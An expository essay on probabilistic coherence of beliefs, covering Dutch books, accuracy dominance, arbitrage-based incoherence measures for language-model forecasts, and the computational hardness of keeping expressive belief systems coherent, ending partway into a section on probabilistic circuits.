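# Restricted but coherent, or expressive but inconsistent: how a reasoner with limited computation should hold its beliefs

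## What makes a set of beliefs coherent, and why want it?

Every reasoner, human or machine, is unsure of most things and has limited time and memory to work them out. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists all study how such a reasoner should hold its beliefs, and their work starts from credences. A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a reasoner gives to a claim. A reasoner may state its credences, as when someone reports a credence of 0.7 in rain by saying they are 70% sure it will rain. Its behaviour may also imply them, as when someone will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains.

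Logic seldom rules out a single credence, but it can rule out a combination of them. Credences are coherent when they all fit one probability distribution. Coherence has been the usual standard for judging whether uncertain beliefs are consistent with each other since the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Possible worlds

The meaning of "fit" depends on the ways in which the claims in question could be true or false together. Each complete, logically possible assignment of true and false to the claims is a possible world, or atom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of two claims about the novelist George Eliot, that she wrote more than six novels and that she wrote more than five. Two claims have four combinations of true and false, but nobody can write more than six novels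 without writing more than five, so only three worlds remain: more than six, exactly six, and five or fewer.

A probability distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the possible worlds. The probability of a claim is the combined weight of the worlds where it is true. Someone who puts 0.5 on "more than six", 0.2 on "exactly six" and 0.3 on "five or fewer" has a credence of 0.5 in "more than six" and 0.7 in "more than five". No division of the weight can make "more than six" likelier than "more than five", so a person with a credence of 0.6 in "more than six" and 0.5 in "more than five" is incoherent, whatever the true number is.

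Coherence can also be described geometrically, which makes the main theorems much easier. A list of *n* credences can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each possible world is also a point, with coordinate 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The coherent points are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit this result to de Finetti. For a claim and its negation there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them, where the two numbers sum to one. The credences (0.6, 0.6) are incoherent because they sum to 1.2, which puts them off the line.

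### Sure losses

The oldest argument for coherence treats credences as prices. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in a claim should regard 60 cents as a fair price, for buyer or seller, of a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Now suppose the reasoner also has credence 0.6 in the claim's negation. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so the reasoner is down 20 cents however things turn out. Such a set of bets, each at odds the reasoner accepts and together a guaranteed loss, is a Dutch book. (With 0.4 in each, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them.)

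De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, showed that credences in any finite collection of claims are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. If the credences fit a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of the bets, which therefore cannot lose in every world. Conversely, if the credences are incoherent, they correspond to a point outside the region of coherent credences. Some flat surface separates that point from the points representing the worlds, and the coefficients of that surface give the stakes of a Dutch book.

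Because the theorem holds in both directions, a search for Dutch books is a complete test of coherence. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that a reasoner who passes it cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same credences. The tester needs to know only the logical relations between the claims, not which claims are true.

### Measuring incoherence

A yes-or-no test treats a rounding error and a wild contradiction alike. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore ask how much a bettor could extract. Number the claims *i* and the worlds *j*. Let $p_i$ be the credence in claim *i*, let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if claim *i* is true in world *j* and 0 if not, and let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake on claim *i*, negative for a bet against it. In world *j* the bettor makes $\sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)$. The arbitrage profit is the largest amount *t* that the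 bettor can be sure of, with total stakes of at most one unit:

$$\max_{b,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i) \ge t \ \text{ for every world } j, \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

This is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it exactly. The computation needed grows polynomially with the number of claims and worlds, but the number of worlds can grow exponentially with the number of claims.

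Andrews and Sarkar work through a particularly incoherent case from their tests of language models. The claims concern a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they sum to 0.7833, so the whole range is overpriced by 0.0334 relative to its parts. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. If the return falls within the range, the bettor collects a third of a unit and pays out a third; if it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, a third of 0.0334, or 0.0111 per unit staked.

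This 0.0111 is also the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent ones, if distance means the largest change to any single credence. Raising each of the parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 closes the gap. No smaller distance is possible, because the changes to the three credences must total at least 0.0334, so at least one credence must change by a third of that or more.

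For every set of credences, the arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences. For any coherent credences $q$, the bettor's average winnings over the distribution behind them are $\sum_i b_i (q_i - p_i)$. Because the stakes total at most one unit, this average cannot exceed the largest single gap between $q_i$ and $p_i$. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed an average one, and this holds for every coherent $q$, so the arbitrage profit is at most the distance to the nearest coherent credences. The bettor can reach this bound because, by the minimax theorem of game theory, a bettor who must fix the stakes before an opponent picks the distribution does as well, in the worst case, as one who may fix them afterwards.

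The measure of incoherence depends on how the bets are limited. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, caps each stake separately instead of capping the total. The bettor's best guaranteed profit then equals a weighted sum of the changes needed to make the credences coherent, whereas under a total cap it depends only on the largest change. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of incoherent reasoners differently, but both equal zero exactly when a reasoner is coherent.

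### What the bookmaker is for

The risk of losing money is a weak argument against incoherence, because hardly anyone faces a cunning bookmaker and people can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's objection that reversing every bet in a Dutch book gives the incoherent reasoner a sure gain.

Ramsey mentioned the bettor only in passing. He found it absurd that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The stock example shows this. A pair of tickets on the two parts pays exactly what a ticket on the whole pays, yet the model priced the pair at 0.7833 and the single ticket at 0.8167. On this reading, the bookmaker's profit is a way to show that the model gave one thing two values, and it does not matter whether anybody ever collects it.

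Even this reading assumes that bets taken together are worth the sum of their separate values, which may not be true. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

### Accuracy

A separate argument for coherence is based on accuracy rather than money. The Brier score of a credence is the squared difference between it and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The earlier reasoner had a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Whichever of the two is true, the credence in it scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the credence in the false one scores 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The reasoner could therefore have known, without learning anything about the claim, that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate.

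This is called accuracy dominance, and Predd and colleagues proved it in general. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible world, while no set has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every world. The result holds for the squared penalty and for any other continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which a reasoner expects its best score from reporting its real credence. If that credence is 0.6, the expected Brier score is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. The unsquared difference is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

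Geometry explains why dominance holds. A set's total Brier score in a given world is its squared distance from that world's point. The perpendicular from an incoherent point to the coherent region meets the region at a point that is nearer than the original to everything in the region, and so to every world. From (0.6, 0.6), that point is (0.5, 0.5). *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set for a wider class of penalties, so the penalty that remains at that set can serve as a measure of incoherence.

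The theorem guarantees that some coherent set of credences beats the incoherent one however the facts turn out, but most coherent sets do not. The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson supply a test case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A trick coin has a known 0.7 chance of heads, and someone has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences score 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.65 if it lands tails. Changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a score of 0.18 on heads but a worse 0.98 on tails, so the new pair does not dominate. Every pair that does dominate moves the credence in heads away from 0.7, the only value the evidence supports. A reasoner who always moved to the nearest coherent credences would land on 0.55 and 0.45 and lose what it knew about the coin. Coherence is a relation among credences, and the theorem does not identify which of them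 is mistaken.

### What coherence leaves out

A reasoner can be perfectly coherent and nearly always wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns all probability to one possible world, which is a valid distribution, so no Dutch book exists.

Coherent beliefs can also be almost uninformative. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, and 50% to its negation, always passes the test that the two sum to one. The same answers pass the test that a claim must be no likelier than anything it implies, and the test that the probabilities of "A" and "B" must sum to those of "A and B" and "A or B". They fail once the questions include three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, because three answers of 50% sum to 150%. How much it means to pass a test therefore depends on which questions the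 test includes.

Calibration is another property that people tend to confuse with coherence. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Kato gives small counterexamples to show that neither property implies the other. A predictor's answers can always be coherent yet unrelated to what happens. For the other direction, suppose it rains on half of all days. Asked whether it will rain, a forecaster answers 1 or 0 and is always right, but asked whether it will stay dry, the same forecaster always answers 0.5. Each series of answers is perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers sum to 1.5 or 0.5 every day. Kato proves that calibration does force coherence on average. In this example, the mean answer to each question is 0.5, so the means sum to 1. If a forecaster's average answers break the laws of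 probability, the forecaster is not calibrated, and this can be established without a record of the outcomes.

Even for a reasoner that mainly needs to be right, coherence matters partly because incoherence can affect decisions. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies coherence over time, which requires a model's present prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. When a coherent model must choose which data to collect next, several standard formulas for the value of a new observation are interchangeable. But for every approximate model in the study, the formulas led to different choices in a substantial share of cases. How much harm this did, however, depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. Reason and colleagues treat incoherence as a warning of possible problems rather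 than proof of them, which seems about right.

### Two kinds of expressiveness

If coherence were the only aim, a reasoner could achieve it easily by holding only one belief. The scores used in the accuracy argument can even favor having fewer beliefs. Credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation have a total Brier score of 0.50, and dropping the negation improves the total to 0.25. Averaging the scores instead of adding them does not help, because a reasoner whose only belief is certainty in a tautology then gets the best possible average. Such scores compare credences over a fixed list of claims, so they cannot determine how long the list should be, and a reasoner that has to act in the world needs a long one.

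The missing quality is expressiveness, which is how many claims, and how many patterns of dependence between them, a way of representing beliefs can capture at a reasonable size. A system can capture many claims but few patterns of dependence, or the reverse.

Coverage is the range of claims that can have a credence. A weather model with variables only for temperature and rainfall has no credence in the claim that a bridge will close, but this doesn't make it any less coherent.

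Dependence concerns how beliefs bear on one another. Suppose a system stores a credence of 0.3 in rain in Boston and 0.3 in rain in New York, and treats the two as independent. It must give 0.09 to rain in both. If storms usually hit the cities together, the right figure might be 0.25, but the system cannot represent that or use rain in Boston as evidence of rain in New York. Its credences are coherent and cover every combination of weather in the two cities, but the credences it gives those combinations are wrong.

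Reason and colleagues give an example in which limiting what a system can represent leads to incoherence. They fit a straight line to data points that lie well away from the origin. A steeper line has to start lower to pass through the same points, so beliefs about the line's slope and starting height should depend on each other. A common approximation keeps separate beliefs about the two and cannot represent this dependence. At any one moment those beliefs form a proper distribution, but the approximation cannot update them exactly, and its present predictions no longer match the average of the predictions it expects to make later. Restricting what a system can represent therefore keeps it coherent over time only if it can still update exactly within the restriction.

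### Local and global

Local inconsistency is a conflict within a small group of beliefs, such as the 0.6 and 0.6, or the three credences about the stock. One such conflict makes the entire set incoherent, and adding beliefs can't fix it, because the bettor can still place the same bets and ignore the rest. Andrews and Sarkar state that their measure, arbitrage profit, never falls as claims are added.

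Local consistency is coherence within every small group of beliefs, and it does not guarantee coherence for the whole set. Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of Ann and Ben will come to a meeting, that exactly one of Ben and Cara will, and that exactly one of Ann and Cara will. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, so a checker that looked at them two at a time would find nothing wrong. But all three can't be true, because at least two of the three people must make the same choice. A bettor who sells this person a third of a ticket on each claim collects a full unit and pays out at most two thirds, for an arbitrage profit of at least a third.

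A reasoner with unlimited computation could hold credences in any claim it can state, represent any pattern of dependence among those claims, and keep all its credences coherent. With limited computation, it must either restrict the claims and dependencies it represents, so that its credences stay coherent and quick to consult, or represent far more and accept that some of its beliefs will conflict.

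## Why can limited computation not deliver rich, fast and coherent beliefs together?

The linear program that computes arbitrage profit takes time polynomial in the number of possible worlds, but *n* logically independent claims have 2^*n* worlds. Ten such claims have 1,024 worlds, 30 have about a billion, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A reasoner with credences in only those 300 claims would have nothing to check, because any numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent for logically independent claims. The difficulty starts when the reasoner also has credences in compounds of them, such as "A or B" or "if C, then not D". An expressive set of beliefs contains many such compounds.

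### Checking a list of credences

In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied the general problem of deciding whether any probability distribution fits a list of logical formulas with a probability given for each, and proved that it is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anyone given the names can confirm such a group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

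Deciding whether credences are coherent is in NP because coherence has a short proof. Any *n* coherent credences are a weighted average of at most *n* + 1 worlds, however many worlds there are, so a list of those worlds and their weights proves coherence. No equally short proof of incoherence is known. A Dutch book proves incoherence, but confirming that a set of bets is a Dutch book requires confirming that the reasoner loses money in every world.

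If a reasoner gives credence 1 to every condition in a list of logical conditions, its credences are coherent exactly when at least one possible world satisfies them all. A fast test of coherence could therefore also be used to decide quickly whether all the conditions in a given list can be true together. That problem is satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, so testing coherence is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The three certainties about which of Ann, Ben and Cara would come to the meeting are a small example of an incoherent list, since no possible world satisfies all three.

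### Reading credences off one distribution

A reasoner can avoid these checks by storing a single joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of values of its variables, and calculating every credence from it. The credences are then coherent. A full table needs 2^*n* entries for *n* yes-or-no variables, but a Bayesian network can be much smaller. For each variable, it stores a distribution conditional on a few other variables, called its parents. The probability of a combination of values is the product of the relevant entries. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, compared with about a billion for the full table.

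The network then takes little storage, but calculating a probability from it may take a lot of computation. The probability of one claim is a sum over all the worlds where it is true. Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that it is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions to a problem rather than just finding out whether one exists. Suppose some variables represent fair coin flips and the rest compute, step by step, whether the flips satisfy a logical formula. The probability that the last variable is true equals the share of coin outcomes that satisfy the formula, so anyone who can calculate it exactly can count the solutions.

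These results leave open the possibility that P = NP, in which case every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time solution. A related result no longer depends on any unproved assumption. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about circuits that only add and multiply. It implies that for some small circuits of this kind, no small circuit can compute the sum of their outputs over every 0-or-1 setting of some inputs. Getting a credence from a joint distribution requires the same kind of sum, taken over the variables one isn't asking about. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the lower bounds in the two proofs as more than polynomial but less than exponential. The best known circuits are exponential in size, and the true minimum could be too. The theorem also covers only circuits that add and multiply, while an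 ordinary computer can perform other operations.

Approximation helps with some questions. To estimate the probability of rain, a program can draw 10,000 worlds from the network and count the rainy ones, which is usually accurate to about a percentage point. To estimate the probability given some evidence, the program must discard every world that doesn't match the evidence, and few worlds remain if the evidence is rare. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-hard*, proved that the difficulty extends to approximation methods in general. Even guaranteeing that the error in a conditional probability stays below one half is NP-hard.

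*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) uses a construction that shows why even rough answers are hard. It adds a new variable *Y* to any formula and allows only worlds in which either *Y* is true and the formula holds, or *Y* is false and all the other variables are true. These worlds are equally likely. If the formula has no solution, the probability of *Y* is 0. If it has *m* solutions, the probability is *m*/(*m* + 1), which is at least a half. An estimate with an error below a quarter would therefore be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

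Leland and Choi use this to rule out a natural compromise, replacing a rich distribution with a similar one that is quick to consult. They measure similarity by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any claim. Finding a replacement within any fixed distance below a quarter is NP-hard for any type of model that can quickly give the probability of any partial assignment of values. Even a replacement that close can be wrong about a rare event's probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

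### Two predictions with no joint distribution

Many machine-learning models store conditional distributions instead of a joint distribution, because people usually want only predictions from them. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of one variable's values when another's value is known. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, asks when two such models could both be consistent with the same joint distribution.

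Suppose one model predicts rain in Boston from the weather in New York, and always gives a probability of 1/2. Another predicts rain in New York from the weather in Boston, and gives 1/2 if Boston is dry and 2/3 if Boston is wet. Each model's probabilities are valid on their own. But under the first model, the weather in the two cities is independent, and under the second, it is not. Dependence is symmetric, so no joint distribution fits both models.

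Emerson uses a general test for such clashes. Let *x* be the weather in Boston and *y* the weather in New York. If a joint distribution exists, then $p(x|y)\,p(y) = p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$ for every pair of values. Choose two values of each variable. If no probability is zero, then

$$p(x_1|y_1)\,p(x_2|y_2)\,p(y_1|x_2)\,p(y_2|x_1) = p(x_1|y_2)\,p(x_2|y_1)\,p(y_1|x_1)\,p(y_2|x_2).$$

To prove this, we multiply both sides by $p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\,p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$. Each side becomes the product of the same four joint probabilities, one for each pairing of an *x* with a *y*. Since the four factors are not zero, we can divide them out again, so the original sides are equal.

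For the two cities, let the subscript 1 stand for dry and 2 for wet. The left side is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. The right side is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/12. The sides differ, so no joint distribution exists.

A bettor could profit from this clash with conditional bets, in which both sides get their money back if the condition fails. A winning ticket pays $1. The bettor sells 14 tickets on rain in Boston if New York is dry and buys 10 on rain in Boston if New York is wet, all at 50 cents each. The bettor also buys 12 tickets on rain in New York if Boston is dry, at 50 cents each, and sells 12 on rain in New York if Boston is wet, at two thirds of a dollar each.

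| Weather | Profit on Boston tickets | Profit on New York tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dry | +$7 | −$6 | +$1 |
| Only New York wet | −$5 | +$6 | +$1 |
| Only Boston wet | −$7 | +$8 | +$1 |
| Both wet | +$5 | −$4 | +$1 |

Conversely, if no probability is zero and every choice of four values passes the test, a joint distribution exists, and Emerson shows how to build it. For any fixed value $x_0$, the ratio $p(y|x_0)/p(x_0|y)$ is proportional to the probability of *y*, so multiplying the ratio by $p(x|y)$ gives the joint distribution up to a constant.

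With one bit for each variable, there is only one equation to check. If *x* and *y* have 30 bits each, there can be about 10^18 independent equations. When both conditionals are given as tables, checking them all is manageable because the work is polynomial in the size of the tables, which are also enormous. But a practical model is a compact program that computes any table entry on request. Emerson represents this program as a small circuit of additions and multiplications, with a limit on the number of digits in any intermediate result. If the circuit can also take the larger of two numbers, it can simulate many ordinary neural networks.

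For such circuits, when no probability is zero, deciding whether two conditionals are compatible is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here that proof is four values that fail the test.

To prove that the problem is as hard as anything in co-NP, Emerson starts from a known hard problem, TAUTOLOGY, which asks whether a formula with *n* variables is true under every assignment. Let *x* and *y* each range over the 2^*n* assignments, and let the model for *x* always give every value the same probability, 1/2^*n*. The model for *y* does the same whenever *x* makes the formula true. When *x* makes it false, the model gives *y* = *x* probability 2/(2^*n* + 1) and every other value 1/(2^*n* + 1). If the formula is always true, both models are uniform and therefore compatible. If even one assignment makes it false, *y*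 depends on *x* in one model but not in the other, so the models are incompatible. A fast compatibility test would therefore also decide TAUTOLOGY quickly. The two cities are the smallest case, with the one-variable formula "Boston is dry".

### Zeros and long loops

Zero probabilities make the problem harder, because a zero on each side makes the equation true automatically. Emerson gives an example from Arnold and Gokhale with three values for each variable, in which every four-value test passes as 0 = 0. The inconsistency appears only in a longer loop, which starts at the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ and changes one variable at a time, always moving to a possible pair. At each step, the conditionals determine the ratio of the new pair's probability to the previous pair's. Six steps lead back to $(x_1, y_1)$, so the six ratios should multiply to 1, but they multiply to 1/8.

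With compact circuits, these loops can be exponentially long, and even finding one means searching a graph too large to write out. Emerson proves that the compatibility problem is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. It includes both NP and co-NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. The result holds whether the joint distribution must match the conditionals everywhere or only where the condition has positive probability.

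Exact zeros matter less for many neural networks because they produce probabilities with softmax, a function that never outputs zero except through rounding. The co-NP-complete version is the relevant one for these networks.

Even when two compact conditionals are compatible, their joint distribution may not be compact. One of Emerson's examples has two variables of *n* bits each, and every conditional probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The 2^(*n*+1) − 1 possible pairs of values form a chain, each half as likely as the last. If *n* is 30, the denominator of the smallest joint probability has over two billion binary digits.

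Emerson also proves that some compatible conditionals have joint probabilities that are all short to write down, yet no compact circuit can calculate them, so long strings of digits are not the only obstacle. The proof assumes that PSPACE is larger than Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains problems of the form "is there some *u* for which every *v* passes a quick test?" Deciding whether conditionals have a joint distribution with short probabilities is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether they have one with a compact circuit is only Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If short probabilities always meant a compact circuit, the two problems would be the same, and so would the two classes. A designer who always starts from a compact joint distribution therefore rules out some compact, compatible predictions.

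### Choosing what to give up

Emerson concludes that a model of many variables has to compromise on tractability, flexibility or coherence. (A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows at most polynomially with its size.) Slow computation may be acceptable when there is good reason to trust the model's structure, as with a simulation based on physical laws. Someone who needs speed and coherence can restrict the model, for example to a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products whose structure keeps exact calculation fast. Someone who needs speed and flexibility must expect some conditionals to be inconsistent with each other.

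Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues (2023), in *Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes*, had found a similar pattern in practice. A neural process is a neural network that takes some observations, such as temperatures at weather stations, and predicts the values at other places. They compared four types, each of which lacks one of four desirable properties:

| Type of neural process | Consistent predictions | Models dependence | Not limited to bell curves | Exact training objective |
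|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gaussian | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Latent | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Autoregressive | no | yes | yes | yes |

The autoregressive type is the paper's own proposal, and it is a conditional neural process used differently. The ordinary version predicts every place separately, so it cannot represent that neighboring places tend to be warm together. In autoregressive use, the program draws a value for one place, adds it to the data as if someone had observed it, and then predicts the next place. The values are now related, but their joint distribution depends on the order in which the program predicts the places, and asking about an extra place can change the predictions for the others.

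Bruinsma and colleagues gained a lot by accepting inconsistency. On artificial sawtooth data, their method beat models designed to represent dependence, with a fraction of the computation for training. They also proved that, with unlimited data and network capacity, it is at least as close to the truth as the Gaussian type. It is somewhat slower, because the network has to run once for each place instead of once in total. Running it on blocks of places is faster and closer to consistent, but loses the dependence within each block.

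In this comparison, "consistent" means only that predictions for different places from the same data fit together. According to *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024), nearly all neural processes are inconsistent in another way, because their predictions before and after new observations do not fit together as Bayes' rule requires. This lets them avoid the Bayes' rule calculation, which is usually intractable. So even among the types with a "yes" for consistency, most are fast partly because they are incoherent in this second way.

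Dependency networks are an older and simpler case. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013), in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, a 2000 paper that later appeared online, trained a separate model to predict each variable from the others. This is much easier than learning a whole joint distribution, but they acknowledge that the resulting conditional distributions are likely to be inconsistent.

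They recover a joint distribution by Gibbs sampling, which starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly redraws each variable from its conditional. The frequencies of the combinations eventually settle down, but if the conditionals clash, the result depends on the order in which the variables are redrawn. With the two cities, a program that redraws Boston, then New York, and then records the pair will record rain in both 1/3 of the time. If it instead records the pair just after redrawing Boston, the figure is 7/24. The first distribution matches the New York model but gives Boston a 4/7 chance of rain when New York is wet, which contradicts the Boston model. The second matches the Boston model but contradicts the New York one.

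The amount of damage depends on how good the separate models are. Heckerman and colleagues cite an argument that small errors in the conditionals cause only small errors in the joint distribution. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, consider that analysis insufficient, because a small change to a sampling procedure can greatly change the distribution it settles on. They prove a firmer bound for a version that picks the next variable at random. On average, the conditionals of the distribution that sampling produces are no further from the true conditionals than the learned ones are. On four training sets, the bound was at most about a third above the actual distance. But it limits only errors in the conditionals, and two distributions with similar conditionals can still differ more as a whole.

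Some uses don't require a coherent joint distribution. Heckerman and colleagues wanted to recommend television programs and web pages. This requires only the probability that a person will like one item given the others they chose, which the program can look up in one of the separate models. The recommendations were almost as accurate as those from a Bayesian network and took less computation.

### Arithmetic

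With finitely many worlds, a reasoner could always become coherent given enough time. But for beliefs about arithmetic, no amount of time is enough if the reasoner must also give probability 1 to every theorem (every sentence that follows from the standard axioms). This requirement is a form of logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

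Suppose a program could calculate a credence for any sentence of arithmetic to any desired precision, and that its credences were all coherent, with every theorem given credence 1. Any sentence whose negation is a theorem would then have credence 0. A second program, the judge, could use the first to get a sentence's credence to within 0.1, then print "high" if the result is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise.

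Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference lets us construct a sentence *G* that is provably equivalent to "the judge prints 'low' for *G*". If the judge prints "low", the record of its calculation is a proof of *G*, so *G* is a theorem with credence 1 and the judge should have printed "high". If the judge prints "high", the record is a proof that *G* is false, so *G* has credence 0 and the judge should have printed "low". Both outcomes are impossible, so if the axioms are consistent, no such judge exists.

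At any moment, a computable reasoner about arithmetic must either doubt some theorems or have credences that are inconsistent in a more obvious way. Faster computers or a proof that P = NP would not change this. If the reasoner only doubts theorems, it can still be coherent in a weaker sense, over a wider set of "worlds" that includes some where a theorem is false.

### Hard in the worst case

The results about NP and related classes concern worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every method for an NP-complete problem is slow on some inputs, but these may not be inputs that anyone cares about. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but says that satisfiability programs and neural networks could still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

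Proofs that a problem is easier than expected can be just as misleading in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that satisfiability requires exponential time in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm can also count solutions in less than exponential time. Exact inference in a Bayesian network can often be translated into this kind of counting, so in theory the result should make inference faster too. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the method used in existing satisfiability programs.

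Emerson's proof, too, depends on unusual inputs. With 30 variables, a formula might be false for only one assignment in a billion. The two models would then disagree only at that value of *x*, where one outcome with a probability of about one in a billion becomes twice as likely, a difference that would rarely matter. The theorem is about exact compatibility, and this construction doesn't show that it is hard to tell whether two models are nearly compatible.

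Common clashes are also easy to find. If 1% of all four-value tests fail for a pair of models, 300 tests chosen at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Andrews and Sarkar could calculate the exact arbitrage profit because they asked about a short list of claims with few possible worlds. Finding incoherence in a flexible model can therefore take little computation. But if the usual assumptions about these classes hold, the theorems rule out a fast method that can certify that any such model has none.

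## What does a system give up to keep its beliefs exactly coherent?

A system that calculates every credence from one joint distribution doesn't need a certificate of coherence, because all its credences fit that distribution. But exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so the system has to limit itself to distributions that allow fast calculation. It gives up whatever those distributions cannot represent at a reasonable size.

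### Treewidth

One way to guarantee fast calculation is to limit how tangled the dependencies between variables can get. Take a model that stores its distribution as a set of tables, each covering a few variables, and call two variables neighbors if they share a table. To find the probabilities of one variable's values, a program removes the other variables one at a time. For each, it multiplies all the tables that include the variable, sums the product over the variable's values, and keeps the result as a new table over the variable's neighbors. Those neighbors now all share a table, so removing one variable can make the next harder to remove.

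Treewidth measures how bad this gets. It is the largest number of neighbors any variable has when the program removes it, under the order that makes this number smallest. If towns lie along a coast road and each shares a table only with the next, the program can start at one end and remove each town when it has at most one neighbor, so the treewidth is 1. The treewidth is 2 for towns on a ring road and 10 for a 10-by-10 grid of towns.

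With *n* variables of *k* values each and a treewidth of *w*, the program handles at most about *n* × *k*^(*w*+1) table entries. For 100 yes-or-no variables, that is 6,400 entries at a treewidth of 5 and about 2.2 × 10^14 at a treewidth of 40. Limiting the number of parents per variable in a Bayesian network keeps storage small but doesn't prevent this growth. A grid network needs only two parents per variable, yet its treewidth increases with the grid's width.

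*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) reviews the usual types of probabilistic model and finds that exact inference is intractable in most. Models with low treewidth are one of two exceptions, but they suit chains and trees of influence, not domains where many things depend on many others at once.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit stores the steps of a calculation instead of a set of tables. Its inputs are simple distributions, usually over one variable each, and it combines them with two kinds of node. A product node multiplies its inputs, treating them as independent. A sum node mixes its inputs into one distribution by taking their weighted average.

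Consider a small circuit for two claims, A and B. It has a "high" component, which gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8, and a "low" component, which gives them 0.2 and 0.1. A sum node mixes the high component with weight 0.3 and the low one with weight 0.7. The probability that both claims are true is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.23.$$

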